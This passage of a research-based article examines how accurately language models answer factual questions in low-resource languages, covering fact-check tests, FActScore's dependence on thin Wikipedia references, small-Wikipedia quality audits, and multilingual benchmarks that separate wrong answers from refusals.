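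Each kind of local source creates different problems at each step:

| Step | Radio archive | Scanned newspaper | Small Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the claim | No transcript gives the exact words | Software misreads letters and accents | Garbled sentences have no clear meaning |
| Search earlier fact-checks | A correction made on air has no web page | A printed correction does not appear in a search | Few articles link to fact-checks |
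| Find evidence | Someone has to listen to hours of recordings | Someone has to browse by date | The article is missing or very short |
| Decide | A recording proves that someone said it, not that it is true | A later issue may have corrected the report | A true fact may be missing, just as a false one would be |

### Models tested on published fact-checks

In *Scaling Truth* (2025), Qazi, Khan and colleagues tested how well models judge public claims from memory. They gave nine models 5,000 claims, in 47 languages, that 174 fact-checking organisations had rated true or false. Three of the four prompts were simple questions in the claim's language, such as "Is this true?" Two people then sorted each response into true, false or "other", which included any hedged answer.

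The researchers measured how often a model gave a definite verdict and how often those verdicts were right. The larger models were more accurate but often gave no definite verdict. Up to 89% of GPT-4o's definite verdicts were right, but with some prompts it gave one for fewer than 40% of claims. Llama-2 7B, a small open model, gave definite verdicts for up to 88% of claims, but only around 60% of those verdicts were right.

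Only four languages had enough claims to compare. The shares of definite verdicts below are calculated from the study's published counts for the three simple prompts.

| Language | Claims | GPT-4o | GPT-4 | Llama-2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,769 | 57% | 48% | 79% |
| Portuguese | 734 | 41% | 27% | 82% |
| Spanish | 525 | 32% | 22% | 68% |
| Hindi | 399 | 30% | 19% | 45% |

The accuracy of definite verdicts varied much less. It was up to 4.3 points lower for Portuguese and Hindi than for English. People asking in Hindi were therefore at a disadvantage mainly because the models gave them clear answers less often.

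Qazi and colleagues also compared 1,000 claims about the Global North with 1,000 about the Global South. GPT-4o gave a definite verdict on 509 of the northern claims but only 224 of the southern ones. It was 3.9 points less accurate on the southern claims, though this could be due to chance. Five other models were 6.2 to 12.1 points less accurate on the southern claims. One of these, the early reasoning model o1-preview, still gave verdicts on 636 southern claims, compared with 781 northern ones. It cost $88.75 per 1,000 claims at November 2024 prices, while GPT-4o cost $2.22 and the smallest models less than $0.10. A small newsroom might have been able to afford only the smallest models, which were most often confidently wrong.

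All nine models are now old, and many current chatbots can search the web. Other tests have found mixed effects of language. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), which covers 61,523 claims, likewise finds that GPT-4o was the best of five models but also the most likely to give no verdict. *Performance unfairness of large language models in cross-language fact-checking* covers 4,500 claims in nine languages and reports better results for those from high-resource languages. But in *Cross-Lingual Fact Verification*, a test on 25 languages, models did better in Indonesian and Polish than in German and Spanish, which have more text online. Languages in Latin script did best, so script may matter as well as the amount of text.

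*Scaling Truth* tested only claims that could be checked. Fact-checking organisations had found enough evidence to publish a rating for each claim, and the researchers kept only those rated clearly true or false, which cut the set from about 241,500 claims, after duplicates were removed, to 137,393. A claim that a fact-checker abandoned because the only evidence was in a lost broadcast could not have entered the test. About 91% of the remaining claims were false, since fact-checkers concentrate on suspicious statements. The researchers added true claims where they could to balance the sample, but the mix still differs from what people ordinarily ask chatbots.

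### How FActScore works

A chatbot's biography of a local politician may contain dozens of claims that no fact-checker has ever examined. FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, scores such an answer automatically in four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims, each containing a single piece of information.
2. A search program retrieves relevant passages from a reference source, usually Wikipedia.
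3. A language model reads the passages and labels each claim as supported or not supported.
4. The score is the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims.

For example, "She was born in Kano in 1970 and became a teacher" contains three atomic claims: the place of birth, the year of birth and the profession. If the reference supports the first two but does not mention teaching, the score is 2/3.

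An answer with only one claim could easily score 100%, so an optional penalty lowers the score of answers with few claims. The score still doesn't measure how informative the claims are. Shafayat, Kim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-FAct* that "attended MIT" and "attended a renowned university" count equally.

They also showed that retrieval matters. When GPT-3.5 judged claims from memory, it approved far too many false ones, overstating the score by an average of 28 percentage points across eight languages compared with human ratings. Their best method, which used retrieved Wikipedia passages and two models, had an average error below one point. A later section covers some methods that don't use references and instead look for signs of uncertainty in the model.

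### How a thin source lowers the score

"Not supported" can mean either that the reference contradicts a claim or that it does not mention it. Suppose an answer contains 100 claims, of which 80 are true, and the reference contains half of the true ones. It supports 40 claims, so the answer scores 40% although 80% of it is true. If *t* is the share of claims that are true and *c* is the reference's coverage of them, then

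score = *t* × *c*

as long as the reference supports no false claims.

Differences in coverage can even reverse a comparison. Suppose a second model answers in another language and only 60% of its claims are true, but the reference in that language covers 90% of the true ones. The second model scores 54% and looks better than the first, although it makes twice as many errors.

Dividing the score by *c* would correct it, but researchers rarely know *c*. To measure *c*, they would need another way to establish which claims are true, and they could use that to score the answer directly.

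### Other Wikipedias as the reference

Shafayat and colleagues measured this error using claims that human annotators had already checked in biographies of 157 people. They replaced each person's English Wikipedia article with an English translation of the article from one of eight other editions. The error was close to zero with the English edition, fairly low with the French, Spanish and German ones, and higher with the Bengali, Korean, Chinese and Arabic ones.

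Errors were smaller for longer articles. To test this further, the researchers selected 100 people with some of the longest articles in each edition who also had English articles. The Swahili articles averaged 866 words in translation, while the English articles on the same people averaged 5,003. Even the French articles were only a little over half as long as the English ones.

Combining all the non-English articles brought the error close to zero, as did combining only the European ones. Combining only the Asian editions still left the score off by about 20 points. This method can't help with a local councillor who has only one short article in one language.

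Shafayat and colleagues therefore translated GPT-4's answers into English for their main comparison of languages and checked them all against the English Wikipedia. The answers were about countries' leaders in 2015. GPT-4 scored 62% in both English and Swahili, 58% in Bengali and 49% in both Korean and Chinese. These scores don't follow the amount of text online, since Chinese has far more than Swahili but scored lower. The Bengali answers were shorter, so they contained fewer correct facts than the score suggests.

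Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024), in *Multilingual hallucination gaps*, compared both kinds of reference on a larger scale. They had six open models write biographies of 485 people in 19 languages. They scored each answer twice, once by translating it and comparing it with the English Wikipedia, and once by comparing it with the Wikipedia in its own language.

| Language of the answer | Score with English Wikipedia | Score with Wikipedia in the same language |
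|---|---|---|
| English | 71.8% | 70.3% |
| High-resource | 69.3% | 58.5% |
| Medium-resource | 61.3% | 47.8% |
| Low-resource | 47.6% | 44.4% |

Answers in medium-resource languages trailed English by 10.5 points when checked against the English reference and by 22.5 points when checked against a reference in their own language. The answers were the same, so more than half of the larger gap came from the choice of reference. For low-resource languages, the gap was about 25 points with either reference. A thin reference can exaggerate how badly models do in smaller languages, but the models did much worse in low-resource languages than in English even against the fullest reference available.

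Thin articles may not explain the whole drop. For the second method, the model that labelled the claims had to work in each language, and it was probably weaker in some of them. It also split the average answer in a low-resource language into 53 claims, compared with 34 after translation. When Chataigner and colleagues compared English Wikipedia pages with themselves, the pages scored only 90–100%, so the method has some error of its own.

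The researchers chose people, many of them American, who had a page in all 19 editions. Somebody known only in Java or Tamil Nadu would not have qualified, so the test is weak evidence about local figures, whose coverage is probably much lower.

Other methods use web search instead of Wikipedia. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), by Jerry Wei and colleagues, has a model search Google for each claim and judge it from the results. This covers many facts that Wikipedia leaves out, but it cannot find an unscanned newspaper, and the results change over time. Another option is to use evidence that people have selected. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims checked by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. However, curated evidence exists only where someone has already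 done the research.

### Facts that software cannot find on the page

Software can miss a fact that a page contains. *FactNet* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) measured this while linking 1.7 billion statements from Wikidata, a free database of facts, to evidence in 316 language editions of Wikipedia. When the subject had a page, the software found evidence for 79% of facts in high-resource languages and 36% in low-resource ones. Matching a fact to the page's text was harder than finding the page.

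Shen and colleagues used human checks to estimate that the software missed 17% of the facts it should have found in the best-resourced language group and 36% in the least-resourced group. If these rates apply to the same facts as the yields, the pages contained about 95% of the facts in the first group (0.79/0.83) and 56% in the second (0.36/0.64). This calculation is rough, but it suggests that low-resource pages contain fewer facts and are harder to search.

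Dates were especially difficult. In the least-resourced languages, the software failed to find evidence for 51% of facts about time, compared with 22% in the best-resourced. Overall, the software most often failed because the page expressed the fact in different words. In smaller languages, it often failed because it could not interpret the infobox, the summary panel beside an article.

Five languages supplied 63.4% of the evidence, while the bottom 200 together supplied 2.7%, so a resource that covers 316 languages can still be of little use for checking claims in most of them.

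Shen and colleagues also asked GPT-4o about 2,000 of these facts. It answered 22.4% of the questions wrongly in English and 44.1% in the least-resourced languages. It declined to answer fewer than 3%. The software therefore found the least evidence for checking errors in the language group where GPT-4o made the most.

### What small Wikipedias contain

The number of articles in a Wikipedia edition is a poor guide to how useful it is for checking claims. In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024) ran every non-English edition through filters that developers normally use to clean up web pages. The filters removed text in the wrong script, identical articles and near-duplicates, amounting to about 29% of all articles and 12% of all characters.

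The Wikipedia edition in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, had 6.1 million articles, 99% of them written by automated programs (bots), according to an earlier estimate. A near-duplicate filter removed 80% of the edition. Bots often fill in the same template with the name and population of one place after another. These articles may be accurate, but they give a fact-checker little beyond those details.

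The Yorùbá edition, where a fact-checker might look for the closed schools, had 33,819 articles. Almost 60% were exact duplicates, and many of these contained only the Yorùbá word for "Reference". In the Assamese edition, the article on Alexander Fleming was mostly a direct copy of the English one. Tatariya and colleagues link this to translation tools, which can mistranslate whole sections or leave them untranslated.

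Some small editions are good, though. The audit sorted editions into four quality groups, and 113 of those in the least-resourced languages were in the best group. One reason may be that dedicated volunteers keep a small edition clean, whereas a large one may be full of near-identical pages made by bots. But the filters checked only script and repetition, so a false article would have passed if it was fluent and original.

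Finding such an article takes an editor who knows the language. Quaremba and colleagues note that smaller language communities usually have fewer active editors, who therefore have more work marking unsupported claims. They counted 6,827 featured articles (those editors consider the best) in English and only 76 in Albanian.

Jacob Judah reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2025 that when Kenneth Wehr, a German student of Greenlandic, took over the Greenlandic Wikipedia, people who did not speak the language had written nearly all of its roughly 1,500 articles. Many had copied text from machine translators. One article put Canada's population at 41. Wehr deleted most of the edition and eventually asked for it to be closed. Wikipedia's language committee agreed, partly because AI tools often produced nonsense in Greenlandic.

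### When the source contains the same error

A machine-translated Wikipedia article may be the only page that mentions a village school, so a wrong date in it is much harder to check elsewhere than a figure such as Canada's population. Developers train models on Wikipedia, which for some languages is one of the few public collections of text. A model can therefore learn the wrong date from the article and repeat it to a user, who looks it up and finds the same article, which seems to confirm it.

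The process can also start when someone asks a chatbot for an article in a small language and publishes it without checking. Later users then find that article when they check another chatbot's answer. The invented cases in *Gilmai v Tol* could have entered an official judgment in much the same way.

The formula for FActScore can include this problem. Let *f* be the share of the model's false claims that also appear in the source. Then

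score = *t* × *c* + (1 − *t*) × *f*

and the chance that a supported claim is true is

P(true | supported) = *t* × *c* / (*t* × *c* + (1 − *t*) × *f*)

With *t* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.5, as before:

| Share of false claims in the source (*f*) | Score | Chance that a supported claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 42% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 80% |

The model's score rises as more of its errors appear in the source, although its answers are no more accurate. In the last row, the model's false claims are as likely as its true ones to appear in the source. Finding a claim there is therefore no evidence that it is true, because 80% of the claims found are true, the same share as before the check.

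Models are easily misled by bad evidence. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (Shah, 2026) tested models on 190 claims in each of four languages, first with the original evidence and then with altered versions. With the original evidence, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, judged 80% of the English claims correctly. Misleading edits cut this to 17%. Accuracy fell more in languages with fewer resources, and translating Greek and Romanian claims into English recovered much but not all of the difference. When another model graded the reasoning behind the verdicts, its grades fell more slowly than accuracy, so some wrong verdicts must have had reasoning that looked sound. Because the edits were deliberate, a badly translated article may mislead a model less often.

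Two sources that agree may share an origin. Some Wikipedia infoboxes take their contents automatically from Wikidata, so finding the same date in both proves little. When independence matters, Shen and colleagues recommend using only evidence from full sentences, which people usually wrote. This is less reliable in Wikipedia editions where machines wrote many of the sentences.

A fact-checker can look at an article's edit history to see when someone added a claim, and at its references to see whether an older source supports it. For the closed schools, a newspaper from 1998 would be much better evidence than a recent article without references, because the newspaper could not have copied the claim from a chatbot. Finding the right page in a scanned archive might take days.

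## What multilingual benchmarks find

When researchers checked biographies against the English Wikipedia, they found more mistakes in low-resource languages than in English. Their scores do not show why. A model may answer a question about Nigeria wrongly in Yorùbá because it handles Yorùbá badly, or because it never learned the fact in any language. Users could get the right answer by asking again in English if the language is the problem, but they need another source if the model never learned the fact.

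A benchmark is a set of test questions with known answers. Researchers can use one to separate these two causes by asking the model each question in both the local language and English.

### The same question in two languages

| | Right in English | Wrong in English |
|---|---|---|
| Right in Yorùbá | The model has the fact and can use it in both languages | The model can recall the fact only in Yorùbá, or the translation spoiled the question |
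| Wrong in Yorùbá | The model has the fact but handles Yorùbá badly | The model probably lacks the fact |

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly in English, 45 in Yorùbá and 40 in both. The 20 it gets right only in English suggest that it has trouble with Yorùbá, while the 35 it gets wrong in both languages suggest that it lacks the facts. The Yorùbá score alone would show 55 wrong answers without separating these two kinds.

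Models can guess, and translators make mistakes, so the result for a single question proves little. Researchers can also include questions whose answers are the same everywhere, such as physics problems. If a model does worse on those in Yorùbá than in English, gaps in its knowledge of Nigeria cannot be the reason.

### Exam questions from 86 countries

Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, applied this design to over 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages. The questions come mainly from school, university and professional exams, and from licensing tests such as those for drivers. GPT-5.5 translated them all into English and sorted them into four types:

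| Type of knowledge | What the answer depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Nothing local | A law of physics |
| Rule-dependent | The country's laws or institutions | The voting age |
| Widely documented | A fact about a place that major English sources record | A capital city |
| Locally embedded | A fact recorded mainly in local sources | A regional dance |

Two people independently sorted a sample of 100 questions. They agreed with each other on 76%, and GPT-5.5's agreement with each person averaged about 80%. The model's sorting was therefore about as consistent as people's, although the line between the last two types is partly a matter of judgement.

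The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models, averaged over languages.

| Model | Universal, local language | Universal, English | Documented, local language | Documented, English | Embedded, local language | Embedded, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1 | 75.5 | 86.4 | 81.7 | 75.2 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 | 76.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 | 72.5 | 63.4 |
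| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0 | 76.0 | 83.3 | 82.2 | 67.0 | 60.8 |
| Gemma 4-31B | 70.9 | 72.1 | 80.0 | 77.9 | 57.0 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 37.5 | 53.8 | 38.4 | 57.6 | 29.5 | 35.4 |

Every model in the study did worse on locally embedded facts than on widely documented ones. In the local language, the four commercial models scored an average of 14.5 points lower on the locally embedded facts. These models did better on place-specific questions in the local language than in English, while 18 of the 20 open models did better in English.

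Part of the local-language advantage probably comes from the translations. Gemini scored 5.6 points higher in local languages even on universal questions, and there is no obvious reason for it to answer physics questions better in Nepali than in English. About 28,000 of the questions concern language and linguistics, and a question about Korean grammar may stop making sense in English. Gemini's local-language advantage was larger on locally embedded facts, at 11.9 points. If translation lowered scores equally on both types of question, the remaining six points or so would come from the model recalling local facts more easily in the local language.

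Romanou and colleagues also measured how often models failed questions in the local language that they had answered correctly in English. Qwen 3-32B, an open Chinese model, failed 33% of such questions when they were place-specific and 27% when they were universal. This gap of about six points was the largest among the 24 models, so when a model answers a local question correctly in English but not in the local language, the usual reason is general difficulty with the language.

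Some facts seem to be missing from the models altogether. Taken together, 23 models did no better than chance in either language on 13.6% of the questions about documented or embedded facts. The share was 34% for Ghana, 30% for Nigeria and 25% for Ethiopia, each of which contributed over 2,000 questions.

Faulty questions could explain some of these failures. GPT-5.5 translated questions from small Nigerian languages such as Jju and Tangale, and not all of the translations were checked. If GPT-5.5 mistranslated a question, models would fail the English version even if they had learned the fact. On nearly half of the failed Ghanaian questions, the models did significantly worse than chance, which means they tended to choose the same wrong options. Either a widespread misconception or an error in the answer key could cause this.

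Multiple-choice questions also hide refusals, because a model that would otherwise decline to answer has to choose an option. With four options, random guessing scores 25%. Llama's 29.5% on locally embedded facts is what a model would score if it could answer 6% of the questions and guessed the rest. In Oromo, a major language of Ethiopia, the best model scored 27%, barely above guessing. The best score in Turkish was 95%, but exams differ in difficulty, and Romanou and colleagues warn against ranking languages by such scores.

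Language is also a poor stand-in for country. On place-specific questions from mainland China, models scored on average 3.6 points higher in Chinese than in English, but on questions from Hong Kong they scored 1.2 points lower in Chinese.

### Nigerian statistics in five languages

Exams from different countries contain different questions, so a model's low score on Nigerian exams could mean that those exams are harder. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using the same 100 questions for Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most are about population and health statistics, such as the average number of children per woman.

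Native speakers wrote the questions in Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá, then translated them into English. The reference answers came from official statistics. The researchers tested six large models and two small ones adapted to Nigerian or other African languages. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

| Country | Asked in English | Asked in Nigerian Pidgin | Asked in Hausa | Asked in Igbo | Asked in Yorùbá |
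|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 20.1 | 17.5 | 15.1 | 13.2 | 11.2 |
| United Kingdom | 49.2 | 44.9 | 35.2 | 34.2 | 27.5 |
| United States | 50.2 | 44.2 | 35.1 | 33.5 | 26.6 |

The score was 29 points lower for English questions about Nigeria than for English questions about the UK. For questions about Nigeria, it was nine points lower in Yorùbá than in English. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge matters more than language.

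The difference is smaller in proportional terms. Switching from English to Yorùbá reduced correct answers by 44% for Nigeria, 44% for the UK and 47% for the US. In English, the models gave 59% fewer correct answers about Nigeria than about the UK. The change of language therefore seems to reduce correct answers by a similar share for each country, but the models start from a much lower number for Nigeria.

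The drop in score from English to Yorùbá also depends on the model. On Nigerian questions, GPT-5.6 fell from 28% to 22%, while Mistral Large 3 fell from 17% to 2%. No model scored above 31% on Nigeria in any language. The two models adapted with extra language training did no better than the large ones, and that training did not supply the missing statistics.

To test whether models had the facts but could not express them in the Nigerian languages, the researchers asked questions in those languages and requested answers in English. This changed the average score by less than two points in each language, so expressing the answer does not seem to have been the main difficulty. Models could still have misunderstood the questions. They averaged 20% when the questions were also in English, compared with 11% for Yorùbá questions, so they had some facts that they failed to produce when asked in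 Yorùbá.

The test covers a narrow set of facts. A single 2024 health survey supplied the answers to 81 of the 100 Nigerian questions, and models averaged only 8.6% on those questions. They averaged 59.8% on 11 questions about the statistical system itself, such as what an abbreviation means. Afolabi and colleagues doubt that the survey's recency explains the low scores, because the models did just as badly on the 2006 census, but only three questions draw on that census. The scoring also counted refusals as wrong, so a score of 20% does not mean that 80% of the answers were false.

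In one test, Claude Opus 5 answered 6,689 English questions about all 54 African countries. It got 98% right on politics and 96% on culture, but only 26% on statistics. The political and cultural questions covered well-known subjects such as leaders and landmarks, so a benchmark limited to them would make the model look reliable. Afolabi and colleagues cite a similar gap in a test on US counties, where accuracy was 57% on descriptive questions and below 16% on numerical ones.

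They also contrast their result with Afri-MCQA, a benchmark of everyday African culture, in which language was the larger obstacle. Models can learn about a custom from many ordinary web pages and still fail to recognise it in a question written in Igbo. By contrast, a survey figure may appear only in a PDF table, so models have little chance to learn it during training.

However, that PDF is public, and a health official who opens it can refute a wrong fertility rate in minutes. The error rate *e* is high for these statistics, but the effort *k* needed to check one is low for anyone who can find and read the survey report.

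### Whether to ask in English

A Nigerian user who asks for official statistics should usually get better results in English. Tests on other subjects give mixed advice.

*Do You Know About My Nation?* (Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) tested eight older models on wars, leaders, monuments and national parks in nine countries. The models often did better in English than in a country's main language. Averaged over the countries, GPT-4 chose the right birth year for leaders 62% of the time in English and 47% in Hindi.

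The questions in that test were originally in English, which could favour English. Romanou and colleagues used questions originally in local languages, and the strongest models did better in the local language. The Nigerian questions were also originally in local languages, but the models still did better in English, so translation cannot fully explain the difference.

For everyday knowledge, the better choice seems to depend on the language. For *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026) collected short answers from local speakers on subjects such as food, school and holidays. The table shows the percentage of GPT-4.1's answers that matched the local speakers' answers in some of the places tested.

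| Place and local language | Local language | English |
|---|---|---|
| France, French | 78.6 | 67.4 |
| Japan, Japanese | 66.4 | 54.0 |
| Egypt, Arabic | 64.6 | 58.2 |
| Ireland, Irish | 41.0 | 60.0 |
| Sri Lanka, Tamil | 38.6 | 47.4 |
| Morocco, Arabic | 31.2 | 43.4 |

The model did better in French and Japanese than in English, but worse in Irish. The scoring required an exact match after software removed some differences in spelling and grammar, so it may have rejected correct answers in varieties that people spell in several ways, such as Moroccan Arabic.

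Translating the same questions can lower one model's score and raise another's. Ko, Chae and colleagues (2025) wrote 938 questions about Korea for *KoSimpleQA* and later translated them into English. HCX SEED-14B, a model from the Korean company Naver, fell from 31.6% correct in Korean to 8.5% in English. The Chinese model Qwen 3-32B rose from 10.5% to 14.5%.

### Wrong answers and refusals

A low score may come from false answers or refusals. A refusal may leave the user without help, but it does not mislead them. Ko and colleagues counted false answers and refusals separately. In the table, the shares of wrong answers in English are calculated from the other two columns.

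| Model and language | Right | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCX SEED-14B, Korean | 31.6% | 6.1% | 62.3% |
| HCX SEED-14B, English | 8.5% | 44.9% | 46.6% |
| HCX SEED-14B, English with reasoning | 15.3% | 0.6% | 84.1% |
| Qwen 3-32B, Korean | 10.5% | 1.0% | 88.5% |
| Qwen 3-32B, English | 14.5% | 1.6% | 83.9% |

HCX gave fewer correct answers in English than in Korean, but also fewer wrong ones, because it refused nearly half the English questions. When it reasoned before answering in English, its correct answers nearly doubled, but its refusals almost disappeared and its wrong answers rose from 47% to 84%. The share of correct answers alone would make this look like an improvement, though a user who couldn't check the answers might be worse off.

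The researchers counted a reply as wrong if it was vague or if it claimed that no record of a documented fact existed. Such a claim is especially misleading where records are sparse, because the user has little reason to doubt it.

HCX had the highest score of the 21 models tested without reasoning, twice that of Llama 3.1-70B, which is five times larger. This suggests that Korean training text can matter more than size. Naver researchers helped run the study, but they tested only open models, so others can check the results.

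*MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found the same trade-off among newer models. Native speakers wrote 1,064 questions from local sources in 11 languages, including Thai, Malay and Portuguese. The questions covered subjects such as customs, history and expressions, and each had one short answer. Each of the 21 models tested answered every question five times.

| Model | Right | Refused | Wrong |
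|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% | 2.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1% | 1.7% | 43.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50.4% | 1.6% | 48.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% | 17.8% | 34.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5% | 38.8% | 21.7% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 24.9% | 9.8% | 65.3% |

Claude Opus 4.7 gave the fewest wrong answers of all 21 models but ranked seventh. The ranking used an F-score, which combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly, so it penalises refusals. This ranking may suit users who can easily check answers, but those with no way to check may prefer the model that is wrong least often.

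The published scores for each language don't separate refusals from errors. Opus 4.7 had an F-score of 69 in French but only 11 in Chinese and 17 in Thai. The earlier Opus 4.6 scored 44 in Chinese and 51 in Thai. Because Opus 4.7 refused much more often overall, it may have declined many Chinese and Thai questions rather than answered them wrongly.

Both benchmarks overstate how often models fail on ordinary questions, because their questions are deliberately difficult. Ko and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of four strong models got wrong. Chen and colleagues reviewed questions that their trial models usually answered correctly, and revised or replaced some of them. The added difficulty makes it easier to compare strong models.

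### Confidence, repetition and web search

Chen and colleagues used their local questions to test three ways users might try to compensate for gaps in a model's knowledge: asking how confident it is, repeating the question and letting it search the web.

The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. When they reported more than 90% confidence, most models were right only 20–50% of the time. Expected calibration error measures this problem as the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. If a model is always 95% confident and gets 45% of its answers right, the error is 50 points. GPT-5.2 had the lowest error, at 34 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most correct answers but had an error of 39 points.

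Asking models the same question up to 32 times often produced at least one correct answer. But the answers frequently included a wrong one too, and a user who doesn't know the fact cannot tell which to keep. Where models had little relevant knowledge, often none of the answers was correct.

General web search raised the scores of GPT-5.2 and Doubao 2.0 Lite by four to five points but did not improve DeepSeek V3.2's. The comparison excludes Gemini, the strongest model, because the researchers could not connect it to the same search system.

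Every question had at least one source with a web address, so missing online records cannot explain the small gains. The search may have failed to find the page, or the model may have failed to use it. An audit of 913 questions in languages other than English found direct evidence in English for only 43. Someone searching only in English would therefore find direct evidence for few of these questions, even though each has a local-language source.

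Translation did not solve the problem either. In a separate comparison, models scored 21.1 when they answered directly in the original language, 25.5 after translation into English, and about 26 with web search, with or without translation.

### Long answers in 30 languages

Short questions are easy to mark, but people often ask chatbots for explanations several paragraphs long. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) estimates how much of the text in these longer answers is false or unsupported in each of 30 languages.

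The researchers first trained a program to mark hallucinated tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes. For training data, they took an existing English dataset of about 30,000 answers with deliberately inserted and labelled errors, and machine-translated it into the other languages.

GPT-4 then wrote questions that could be answered from selected Wikipedia articles in each language. Eleven small open models answered more than 51,000 of these questions. The detector compared each answer with the source article and marked the suspect tokens.

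A detector can miss errors and raise false alarms, so the researchers corrected its count:

hallucination rate = (*P* × *H*) / (*R* × *N*)

*H* is the number of tokens the detector marked, and *N* is the total number of tokens. *P* is the detector's precision, the share of its marks that are correct, and *R* is its recall, the share of hallucinated tokens it finds. If it marks 1,000 of 10,000 tokens with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.5, then 800 of the marks are correct, and these are half of the 1,600 hallucinated tokens. The corrected rate is therefore 16%, instead of the raw 10%.

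Across 30 languages, ul Islam and colleagues found no correlation between the hallucination rate and either the number of Wikipedia articles in a language or the amount of its text in Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. The rate was lowest in Sindhi, at 5.8%, although the Sindhi Wikipedia had only about 18,000 articles. It was highest in Hebrew, at 16.8%.

This is important evidence against the assumption that a language with less online text must have a higher share of hallucinated content. It covers far more languages than most tests of long answers, and the correction is meant to keep a weak detector from creating false differences between languages.

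Answers tended to be longer in languages with more online text, so they contained more hallucinated tokens in total. If the hallucination rate is 10% in two languages, a 400-token answer in one contains 40 hallucinated tokens and a 150-token answer in the other contains 15. The shorter answer also gives the user less information, which the rate does not measure.

The choice of questions may have hidden some disadvantages for low-resource languages. The researchers drew each language's questions from its own Wikipedia articles and used only articles with at least 2,000 characters and signs of active editing, so the Sindhi questions were about subjects that Sindhi editors had covered well. Chataigner and colleagues, who found lower accuracy in low-resource languages, asked for biographies of the same people in every language. Models can do worse in a language on a shared set of subjects without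 having a higher error rate on the subjects its Wikipedia covers well.

The correction is also less certain for low-resource languages. To measure precision and recall, the researchers had GPT-4 insert errors into answers in all 30 languages. People labelled errors only in Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. Rates based on the two kinds of labels correlated strongly (0.83) in those five languages, but both calculations used the same number of marked tokens, so some agreement was inevitable. None of the five is a low-resource language, so the comparison does little to show whether the Sindhi rate is accurate.

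### Why Icelandic can still have more errors

*A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) found higher error rates in languages with less online text. Models received a Wikipedia passage and a question whose answer appeared word for word in it. A detector then marked any tokens in the model's answer that it classified as unfaithful to the passage. The table shows the percentage of answers with at least one marked token.

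| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7 | 17 | 52 | 60 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2 | 4 | 12 | 26 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3 | 6 | 13 | 27 |
| Cogito-Qwen-32B | 1 | 6 | 9 | 18 |
| Cogito-Llama-70B | 3 | 6 | 8 | 19 |

This does not contradict the result for long answers, because the two studies measured different abilities. A model given the passage has to read the Icelandic text and answer in Icelandic, but does not have to remember the fact. For long answers, the model had to recall the facts itself and could choose which details to include. A model may therefore often misread Icelandic passages without having a larger share of false details in its long answers.

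The measures also differ. Thoresen and Smart counted any answer with at least one marked token, while ul Islam and colleagues calculated the share of all tokens that were marked. But Icelandic also had the highest share of marked tokens in every model, so the difference in measures alone does not explain the results.

Detector errors could exaggerate the Icelandic rate and account for part of the gap. Thoresen and Smart did not correct for false alarms and warn that these may be more common in languages with less reliable training data. Models also tend to split words in such languages into more tokens, which gives the detector more chances to mark one by mistake. Four languages are also too few to establish a general trend.

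A user can check an Icelandic answer against the passage, but a user who asked for a summary because they could not read the passage would need help from someone who can.

### Facts without an answer key

A benchmark can cover only the facts in its answer key, and the researchers took their keys from different sources:

| Benchmark | Source of the correct answers | Treatment of refusals |
|---|---|---|
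| Romanou and colleagues | Exam answer keys | Models had to choose an option |
| Afolabi and colleagues | Official statistics | Counted as wrong |
| Chen and colleagues | Local sources with web addresses | Counted separately |
| Ko and colleagues | Sources with web addresses | Counted separately |
| Ousidhoum and colleagues | Local speakers | Not separated from errors |
| ul Islam and colleagues | Longer, actively edited Wikipedia articles | Not reported separately |
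| Thoresen and Smart | Wikipedia passages | Not reported separately |

Dropping questions that lack a clear official answer can remove the hardest cases from a benchmark. In their test on 54 African countries, Afolabi and colleagues dropped a question about a country if the official value was missing or ambiguous. Most countries kept 122 to 125 questions, but Chad, the Central African Republic, Eritrea, Libya and Seychelles kept 120 or fewer. These five were among the countries where Claude Opus 5 did worst on the remaining questions, averaging about 32% compared with 40% overall. The test doesn't measure how the model would have done on the dropped questions.

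Benchmark builders can go beyond written sources by asking local speakers, as Ousidhoum and colleagues did. This works for matters many people know, such as when families eat dinner, but less well for the wording of an unpublished judgment or the number of cancer cases in a district, which the speakers may not know.

A simple calculation shows how much the missing facts could matter. Let *v* be the share of users' questions for which a usable record exists, *e*₁ the model's error rate on those questions and *e*₂ its error rate on the rest. Then

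overall error rate = *v* × *e*₁ + (1 − *v*) × *e*₂

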